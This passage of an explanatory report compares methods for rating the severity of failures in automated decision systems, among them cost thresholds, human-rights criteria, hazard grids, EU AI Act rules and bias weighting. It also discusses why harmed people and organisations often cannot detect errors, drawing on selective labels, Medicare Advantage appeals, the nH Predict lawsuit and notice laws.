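p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9.

The formula can also be used in reverse, since a threshold of t implies that a false positive is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. The bank's 0.8 implies that a wrong freeze is four times as bad as a missed theft, and a 2% threshold for lung cancer scans implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless scan. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 implies that a needless welfare investigation is only about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. The true ratio was probably lower still, because the formula assumes that a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance, and Smart Check tended to score ordinary applicants too high.

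An assessment of severity depends heavily on whose costs it includes. Suppose a wrong freeze costs a bank £20 in staff time and a missed theft costs it £2,000. The bank should then freeze any account with more than about a 1% chance of being stolen. If it also counts the £500 that a wrong freeze costs the customer in late rent and charges, the threshold rises to about 21%.

Managers usually choose these figures, and the people harmed by the errors have no say. Researchers have given managers little help in choosing them. *Measuring What Matters*, a review of nearly 800 measures for evaluating the ethics of AI, found that many lack guidance on setting a meaningful threshold.

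People who don't know a person's circumstances may also underestimate the harm. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), evaluators rated the safety of financial and health advice from three language models. Those who knew nothing about the user rated the same answers as significantly safer than those who knew the user's circumstances. A manager who pictures an average customer may likewise underestimate how much a frozen account harms someone whose rent is due.

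### Depth, numbers and remedy

Human-rights law starts from the person harmed. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, tell companies to judge severity by three things:

- Scale: how grave the harm is for each person.
- Scope: how many people it affects.
- Irremediability: how far anyone can restore those people to the position they were in before.

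A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become permanent if it waited. A grave harm stays a priority even if it is unlikely, whereas it could rank low if the company multiplied severity by probability.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adapted this approach for AI in a method called HUDERIA, which its AI committee adopted in 2024. Assessors first examine the system's context to decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. They consult the people the system may affect, rate the possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plan how to prevent or repair them. HUDERIA is guidance, so governments don't have to use it.

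The consultation addresses the main weakness of the cost formula by letting the people subject to a decision say how an error would harm them. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to Smart Check more than a year before the live pilot went ahead.

The method also relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. It has no rule for comparing a grave harm to one person with a moderate harm to a thousand, so two careful assessors can rank the same systems differently.

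### Severity and frequency grids

Safety engineers put each hazard in a grid, with severity along one side and frequency along the other. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapts a US military standard for this purpose. The proposal has four severity categories, which this table shortens:

| Category | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm" |
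| 2. Critical | Discrimination or manipulation that may cause mental or physical harm, or a consequential error affecting many people |
| 3. Major | Injury, or a consequential error affecting a few people |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

Frequency runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresented people with darker skin, so it may miss their cancers. This hazard gets a rating of 2B (critical and probable). The developers then change the system and rate the hazard again, repeating until the remaining risk is acceptable.

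The grid covers harm from systems that work as intended, such as the health-needs score. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each intended use, with a description of the conditions the system is designed for. For Epic's sepsis model, that would have meant asking whether a new hospital's patients and records resembled those in the training data.

The frequency of a harm is harder to assess than its severity. Engineers can measure how often a metal part breaks, but Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Estimating the likelihood of a harm is therefore an open problem, which the proposal doesn't try to solve. Whether an error seems remote also depends on whether it is counted per search or per month. British police run so many face searches that an error occurring once in 10,000 searches would happen two or three times a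 month.

The severity categories can give odd results. One assessor could count Angela Lipps's five months in jail as an error affecting a few people and put it in the third of four categories. Another could call it "direct harm" and put it in the first.

### Serious incidents in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't prescribe a scale. Instead it sets a line above which a failure counts as a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

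- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities once it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

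The word "indirectly" matters because most of the systems in these cases harm people through somebody else's decision. A wrongful arrest can still meet the definition even though an officer made it. Under the third item, discrimination can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, welfare decisions and policing. Content moderation isn't on the list. The Act exempts software that detects financial fraud from its rules on credit scoring, so the bank's frozen accounts would probably not count. Separate vehicle-safety law covers most of what a driverless car does.

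The Act also requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe:

- how, how often and for how long they will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
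- the specific harms those groups could suffer
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

They then have to report the results to the authorities. A welfare office would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants would not.

None of this yet applies to the systems described here. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Impact assessments will be required from December 2027. In practice, so will incident reporting for the listed uses, because it applies only to systems classed as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had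 a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

### Weighting bias by its consequences

Most bias tests treat a stereotype in a news summary and a biased medical recommendation as equally important. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried to correct this. They tested eight language models on 12 datasets and gave each dataset a weight:

- Severe harm, weight 3: medical decisions, legal judgments, recruitment and mental health.
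- Moderate harm, weight 2: education, recommendations and translation.
- Mild harm, weight 1: news summaries and general chatbots.

They assigned the tiers by asking whether people can reverse the harm, whether it falls on vulnerable groups, and whether it is immediate or builds up slowly. Context can change the tier, so translating a patient's consent form would count as severe. If w is a dataset's weight and s the model's fairness score on it, from 0 to 1, the overall score is

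HALF = 100 × (sum of w × s) ÷ (sum of w)

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights change the rankings substantially, moving GPT-4.1 from second place to well down the list. However, for all eight models, their unweighted figure matches the score on a single dataset, BBQ, which tests chatbots for stereotypes, and not the average of the 12 scores in their table. The third column below gives the actual averages for five of the models.

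| Model | Unweighted, as reported | Average of the 12 scores | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

With the correct averages, GPT-4.1 ranks fifth with or without the weights. The weights only swap o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, and swap two small Llama models that had almost equal scores. The ranking changes so little partly because half of the datasets are in the severe tier, so they already dominate the plain average.

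The scores also measure how a model compares with the other seven, not how much its behaviour changes. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental-health dataset, where mentioning a person's sex, age or ethnicity lowered its accuracy measure by about 2 to 3 points. Llama 8B scored 0.12 on another such dataset, where the drop was 6 to 35 points, mostly because it refused to answer. The two models got nearly the same score for very different failures, and the weights can't correct for this.

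HALF's idea of weighting each kind of use by severity is still good, and an employer choosing a model should care more about its recruitment score than its average score. But one weight per kind of use is a crude measure of severity, since a biased recruitment tool can deny someone an interview or have no effect.

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) study which kinds of harm people expect from which kinds of bias, a question that comes before how severe the harm is. They wrote short scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring, each showing one of five types of bias from the point of view of someone involved in or affected by the system. One type is measurement bias, in which a poor proxy stands in for what matters, as cost did for health needs. They then had human participants and a language model select which of Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm could follow. The answers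 differed with the type of bias and the setting, so a team can't assume that a list of harms from one field will apply to another.

ECHO could help a team notice a harm before building anything. But it records what people find plausible, which isn't evidence of how often a harm happens or how bad it is.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate severity directly. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds and rated 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years.

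The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. These are three of them, shortened:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
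| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to conditions like apartheid |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The five risks with the highest average severity scored from 3.44 to 3.49. They included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information, but not discrimination. However, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it.

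That figure is surprisingly high for discrimination, and there are good reasons to doubt it. At most 100 of the experts rated this risk. All of them said they had expertise in it, and people who study a danger may overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

The experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind. One thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic even without worldwide oppression. Another expert estimated a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, citing AI in hiring, credit, insurance and health care. Assuming practical precautions, the same expert lowered the chance of severe harm to 20%.

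A third questioned what the harm should be compared with, giving the example of kidney-function formulas that kept some patients from getting a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive test that those patients' insurance won't cover, it's unclear how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula. The same problem affects any severity estimate for the sepsis alarm.

The experts agreed much more about who is exposed. For nearly all the risks, they rated users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave affected people little or moderate responsibility for prevention. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose models. Many of the systems in the eight cases didn't use a general-purpose model, so more of the responsibility for those probably lies with the specialist vendor and the organisation that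 set the threshold.

### The eight cases on one scale

The table below rates the eight cases by the three human-rights criteria. Depth is high for death, serious illness or injury, or loss of liberty; medium for losing a job, income, care or an account that someone relied on; and low for an inconvenience. The number of people affected is small below 100, medium up to 10,000 and large above that.

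| Case | Depth | People affected | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face searches | High: up to six months in jail | Small: about 20 known arrests | Partly: money can't give back the time |
| Driverless cars | High: one death and one severe injury | Small | No |
| Health-needs score | Medium to high: less care for very ill people | Probably large, but nobody has counted | Partly: lost health may not return |
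| Dutch benefits model | Medium: benefits stopped and reclaimed | Medium: about 5,500 recognised victims among those it selected by 2024 | Partly: compensation came years later |
| Applicant screening | Medium: a lost job, if the allegations are true | Unknown | Partly: someone else has the job |
| Sepsis alarm | High, if a missed alert delays treatment | Unknown | Not if the patient dies |
| Content moderation | Low for most, medium for banned users | Large for posts, unknown for bans | Mostly: platforms can restore posts and accounts |
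| Contracts, grants and CVs | Medium: lost funding or services | Medium: over 1,400 grants and at least two dozen contracts | Mostly for grants, less so for services |

No case is worst on every criterion. The most severe proven harms affected few people, while for some of the systems that score the most people, no reliable count of victims exists. An "unknown" rating doesn't mean the harm is low, so anyone who leaves those cases until last may be putting off the worst one.

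A different scale would rank these failures differently. Elaine Herzberg's death belongs in Khlaaf's top category, but it is only level 3 of 5 on the scale by Saeri and colleagues, which also has to cover events that kill a million people. The Dutch childcare scandal reaches level 4 on that scale for its financial cost alone, because the state has paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation. However, the model selected only some of the victims.

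### Where the methods disagree

The methods disagree most sharply over how to weigh many small losses against one grave one. Meta counted about 52.7 million enforcement mistakes on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. If each mistake cost a user $1 and a death counts as $10 million, the cost method treats that quarter's mistakes as about as bad as five deaths. The human-rights method would give even one death priority over all of them, since Meta can restore a wrongly removed holiday photo and the person who posted it lost very little.

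Adding up harms can justify killing someone to spare millions of people a nuisance. Refusing to add them up would mean that no number of small losses could ever matter more than one serious injury, yet people accept some road deaths in exchange for faster journeys. It seems sensible to use total harm to choose a threshold within one system, where the errors are much alike, and the human-rights criteria to decide which system to repair first.

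The cost formula also assumes that each error does the same damage no matter whom it affects. It gives the same total whether wrongful rejections are spread across many job applicants or fall repeatedly on the same few, as happens when employers share a screening tool. But for someone with no other offers, the tenth rejection does far more harm than the first.

Harms to a group cause a similar problem. An assessor who grades each of the bank's mistaken freezes separately will call them all minor, even if they mostly affect customers who send money abroad. Harm from the health-needs score is even harder to assess, because a patient who wasn't offered a nurse has no incident to report. EU law has the same gap in practice, because discrimination can count as a serious incident, but a supplier has to report it only after somebody has noticed it.

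Saeri and colleagues' scale rates differential treatment separately, but it defines the levels with words such as "systemic" and "widespread", which assessors can interpret differently. An assessor could instead grade the same failure twice, once for the person and once for the group, using the difference in error rates and the number of people exposed to it. The bank could do this only if it recorded which customers send money abroad and later checked which freezes were wrong.

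## Which failures the people harmed can see

An assessor can grade only the failures that somebody has noticed, and the person harmed is often in a poor position to notice them. The table below shows whether the person harmed in each of the eight cases knew about the loss, about the system's part in it, and about the error.

| Case | Knew of the loss? | Knew of the system's part? | Knew of the error? | Who exposed it |
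|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face searches | Yes | Often not | Yes: they knew they were innocent | Victims, lawyers and journalists; an official test measured the bias |
| Driverless cars | Yes, or their families did | Yes | Yes, but not what the software got wrong | Accident investigators, regulators and school districts |
| Health-needs score | No | No | No | Researchers with patient records |
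| Dutch benefits model | Yes | No | Partly, but not that nationality counted | Official investigations |
| Applicant screening | Yes | Sometimes suspected | No, if there was one | Nobody yet: a lawsuit is under way |
| Sepsis alarm | Only of the illness | No | No | Researchers at other hospitals |
| Content moderation | Yes | Usually suspected | Often, though some never learned which post was at issue | Users and journalists |
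| Contracts, grants and CVs | Grant holders yes, patients mostly not | Not at first | Partly | Journalists, officials and a court |

People notice a loss when a system takes away something they had. Alvi Choudhury lost his freedom when he was held in a cell overnight, and the Dutch parents lost a monthly payment. A patient whom the health-needs score ranked too low missed out on a nurse's help, but nobody had ever offered it to her, so she had no change to notice.

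Whether people can tell that a system has made an error depends mostly on whether they already know the fact it got wrong. Angela Lipps knew she had never been to North Dakota, and Mark knew why he had photographed his son. A job applicant, though, doesn't know how well the other applicants would have done the job. So people usually realise that somebody has made a mistake when a system wrongly accuses them, but usually not when it ranks them wrongly, even if they know they were rejected.

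The Dutch parents fit this less well, because some of them had left out a document. Those parents could see that the penalty was absurd, but not that the model had selected them partly for their nationality.

Whether people learn that an AI system was involved depends mostly on what the organisation tells them. A driverless car is the exception, because nobody needs to be told that software was driving.

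Bias is especially hard to detect from one case. Suppose a screening tool gives interviews to 10% of qualified younger applicants and 8% of equally qualified older ones. A rejected older applicant learns almost nothing from the result, since a fair tool would have rejected her 90% of the time and this one does so 92% of the time. Her rejection multiplies the odds that the tool is biased by 0.92 ÷ 0.90, an increase of about 2%. Someone comparing 10,000 qualified applicants from each group would find about 1,000 interviews among the younger applicants and 800 among the older ones, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Usually only the employer, the vendor or a researcher with their data can make that comparison.

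### What the organisation never learns

Sometimes the organisation can't see the failure either. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how well someone works only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had accepted someone the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right. When the officer had refused someone the system would have accepted, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

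Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It lends to 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The bank would see exactly these results whether 600 people in group B could have repaid or only 240:

| | Group A | Group B, if 600 would repay | Group B, if 240 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Loans repaid | 450 | 180 | 180 |
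| Good payers refused | 150 | 420 | 60 |
| Share of good payers accepted | 75% | 30% | 75% |

In the middle column the bank refuses most of the good payers in group B. In the last column it treats good payers in both groups alike. The bank knows it accepts fewer people from group B, but it can't tell from its repayment records alone whether that is justified.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted people don't guarantee fairness among all applicants. The clearest case is equality of opportunity, which requires a bank to accept the same share of good payers from each group. If the bank checks this using only the people it accepted, the share is 100% for each group by definition, so the check can't reveal a gap however unfair the bank is.

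One remedy is to have a second model guess how the rejected people would have done. But the guesses can distort the comparison. If the gap is the share of group B who would repay minus the share of group A, then

measured gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank rejects, and e is the average error in the guesses about those people. The bank rejects 80% of group B and 50% of group A. Suppose the second model underestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups. The added term is then −0.08 + 0.05, or −0.03. Group B looks 3 points less creditworthy relative to group A than it is, even though the model's average error is the same for both.

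A more reliable remedy is for the bank to lend to some people it would normally reject and see whether they repay. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that encourages this, and on partly simulated data it was almost as fair as a system given everyone's true outcome. A real bank would lose money on some of those loans.

Hidden errors also tend to hurt someone other than the decision-maker. D'Amour points out that a lender can observe the bad loans it loses money on, but nobody observes which refusals were wrong, and those hurt the applicant. A lender that corrects only the mistakes it can see will therefore become more cautious and have little reason to find out whom it is wrongly turning away.

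The same problem affects bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe the outcome the risk score was supposed to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in medical testing, child welfare, policing and content moderation. In fraud detection, the hidden errors are the missed cases, because officials investigate the people a model flags and learn little about the others.

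The health-needs score was an exception. The hospital recorded patients' illnesses whether or not they joined the programme, so researchers could check what had happened to people with low scores. As a result, this failure is one of the best documented, even though it was one of the hardest for the people harmed to see.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Appeals can reveal errors that an organisation's own records miss. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide US government-funded health insurance, mainly for older people. Many treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve them before it will pay.

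In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

As with appeals to online platforms, the reversal rate covers only the decisions that people challenged, so it isn't the error rate for all denials. These figures imply about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, which leaves about 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

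The true share is probably well below 80%, because doctors have more reason to appeal when they have a strong case. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that people accept the decisions. A reversal doesn't always show that the first decision was unreasonable, since KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document. Either way, the patient may have had to wait for treatment.

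KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest figures, for 2025. Six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied an average of 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures don't necessarily show that decisions improved after 2024, because they cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones and KFF averaged them differently.

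Reversals were less common in two other parts of the American insurance system, at 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that an independent body automatically reviews any denial that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds, which may make those insurers consider appeals more carefully. A high reversal rate can therefore reflect a good appeals process as well as bad first decisions. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a reported rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that there weren't any.

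Reversal rates are more informative when they are extreme. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for short stays in nursing facilities after hospital treatment. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. For UnitedHealth the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer that reverses nearly every appealed denial has good reason to check a random sample of the denials nobody appealed.

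### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of those nursing-facility requests. It also makes nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 that alleges the company used nH Predict to deny care.

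Lokken's family could see that the payments had stopped and disagreed with the decision, but the tool's alleged role became public through journalists. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the lawsuit followed an investigation by the news site STAT, which described internal documents that set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it a guide to the care a patient may need and said those decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But if staff had to stay within 1% of the tool's prediction, using it as a guide would differ little from letting it decide.

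Social media posts have repeated the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The lawsuit bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. That share can't establish the tool's error rate if few denials are appealed, and the lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 0.2% of 100,000 denials led to an appeal and 90% of those appeals succeeded, there would be 180 known reversals and 99,800 denials that nobody had appealed.

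The inspector general's figures can't establish one either. They concern requests for admission, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying during his care. naviHealth's denial rates were also much higher for long-term hospitals (73%) and rehabilitation hospitals (68%), where a court has accepted that it doesn't use nH Predict. Appeals succeeded much less often in those settings too. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. High denial rates can therefore occur without this tool.

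The lawsuit may reveal more than the appeals have. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' judgement. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code, data or rules. According to a Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict. That is relevant evidence, but it doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the company adopted the two together.

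The remaining case is mainly a contract dispute over whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth's plan documents said they would. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing over possible defences and damages in August 2026. No court has yet decided what part the tool played.

### Rights to notice and explanation

Few people can sue an insurer to find out how it made a decision, so some laws require organisations to tell them.

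American law has required notices for some refusals since the 1970s. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender, landlord or employer that turns someone down because of a report from an outside agency must say so and name the agency. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles people to the specific reasons why a lender refused them. These notices show people what they were refused, where the data came from and sometimes what the error was. But people get no notice when a bank never offers them a cheaper loan, and an employer that ranks CVs with its own software may not have to send one.

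The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means. The case concerned a woman whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good.

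According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company tells a customer it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, she can check whether it has her address history right.

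The court also limited the use of trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In Idaho, by contrast, plaintiffs needed a class action to overcome the state's claim that its Medicaid formula was a trade secret.

The GDPR right has gaps too. People have to ask for the information, so they must first suspect that there is something to ask about. An organisation can also argue that a person made the decision and the software only advised. Even a full answer covers only one person's data, so it can't show that the system treats a whole group worse.

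Article 86 of the EU's AI Act narrows one of these gaps by letting people ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if a human official made it using the system's output. It applies only to high-risk uses on the Act's list, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In practice it won't help anyone until December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules start. A separate provision will require organisations to tell people when such systems are used to make or assist decisions about them, which should help people who don't know to ask.

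### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The new law was signed on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

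Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists what people will be entitled to after an adverse decision:

- a plain description of the tool's role, within 30 days
- the personal data it used, and correction of any factual mistakes
- meaningful human review and reconsideration.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the 1970 credit law, though Colorado's law covers much more than credit reports. A rejected job applicant would learn within a month that software had influenced the result. Derek Mobley had to infer this from an email that arrived in the middle of the night.

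But the new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). That is a serious loss, because discrimination is the failure that individual notices reveal least well. The old duty would have given organisations a reason to compare groups, which rejected applicants can't do for themselves. People also can't sue under the new law. The state's attorney general will enforce it, and, according to BillTrack50 (2026), organisations will get 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general acts.

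### Whether notices help people find errors

Notices seem to work best when the error is a fact the person can check. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help, and 26% found at least one potentially important mistake. The agencies changed the reports of about four in five of the people who disputed mistakes. These changes moved about 5% of all participants into a better credit category. Fewer people would probably have found the mistakes without help.

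Explanations of a model's reasoning have a weaker record. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) showed participants an AI system's guesses at people's occupations from short biographies, with the words that influenced each guess highlighted. The explanations changed how fair participants thought the system was and how often they followed it, but didn't help them tell right guesses from wrong ones. The participants were reviewing decisions about others. Someone judging a decision about herself knows more about the facts of her case but less about how the system treats everyone else.

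A notice also has to arrive and be readable. HHS OIG's audit *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply* found that some of the health plan's denial notices came late, lacked contact details or weren't in the patient's language. It estimates that 21% of the plan's denials in 2023 broke at least one federal or state rule, though not all of those breaches concerned notices.

### Incident databases, audits and logs

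Researchers often study AI failures through public databases of incidents, which inherit the same blind spots. The AI Incident Database relies on outside reports, such as news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. Roughly,

recorded incidents = harmful events × chance that somebody reports each one

Suppose police wrongly arrest 100 people, and journalists hear about 20 of them. Suppose also that 10,000 patients do not get a nurse because of a faulty score, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in the news. A database built from news reports would then list 20 arrests and about one patient, even though the faulty score harmed 100 times as many people as the arrests did.

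The number of entries can also mislead because one entry may cover many events. The database's entry on undisclosed police face searches covers cases across the United States, including Miami, where police ran 2,500 searches and told fewer than 7% of defendants about them. Databases are useful for learning how a failure can happen, but they are a poor guide to which failures are most common. A rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

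Audits can find failures that nobody has complained about, as they did with the health-needs score and the sepsis alarm. Selective labels limit what an auditor can learn from an organisation's records, but auditors can still test for bias with experiments that change only the name on a CV. These experiments don't need a record of how the applicant would have done the job, because the name shouldn't matter. They can show that a tool is biased without identifying any real applicant who lost an interview because of the bias.

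Logs, by contrast, help by connecting a system to a particular person. The data Uber's car recorded let investigators reconstruct how it had classified Elaine Herzberg several times a second. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant could then find out, through a court or regulator, whether a tool had scored her.

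Logs are less useful for detecting bias if they don't record which group each person belongs to, as Workday's data left out applicants' ages. Keeping logs for six months is also short compared with the time it takes to uncover a failure. The Dutch tax authority used its benefits model for more than six years, until November 2019. If it had kept each log for only six months, it could have deleted the last one before the data protection authority ruled against it in July 2020.
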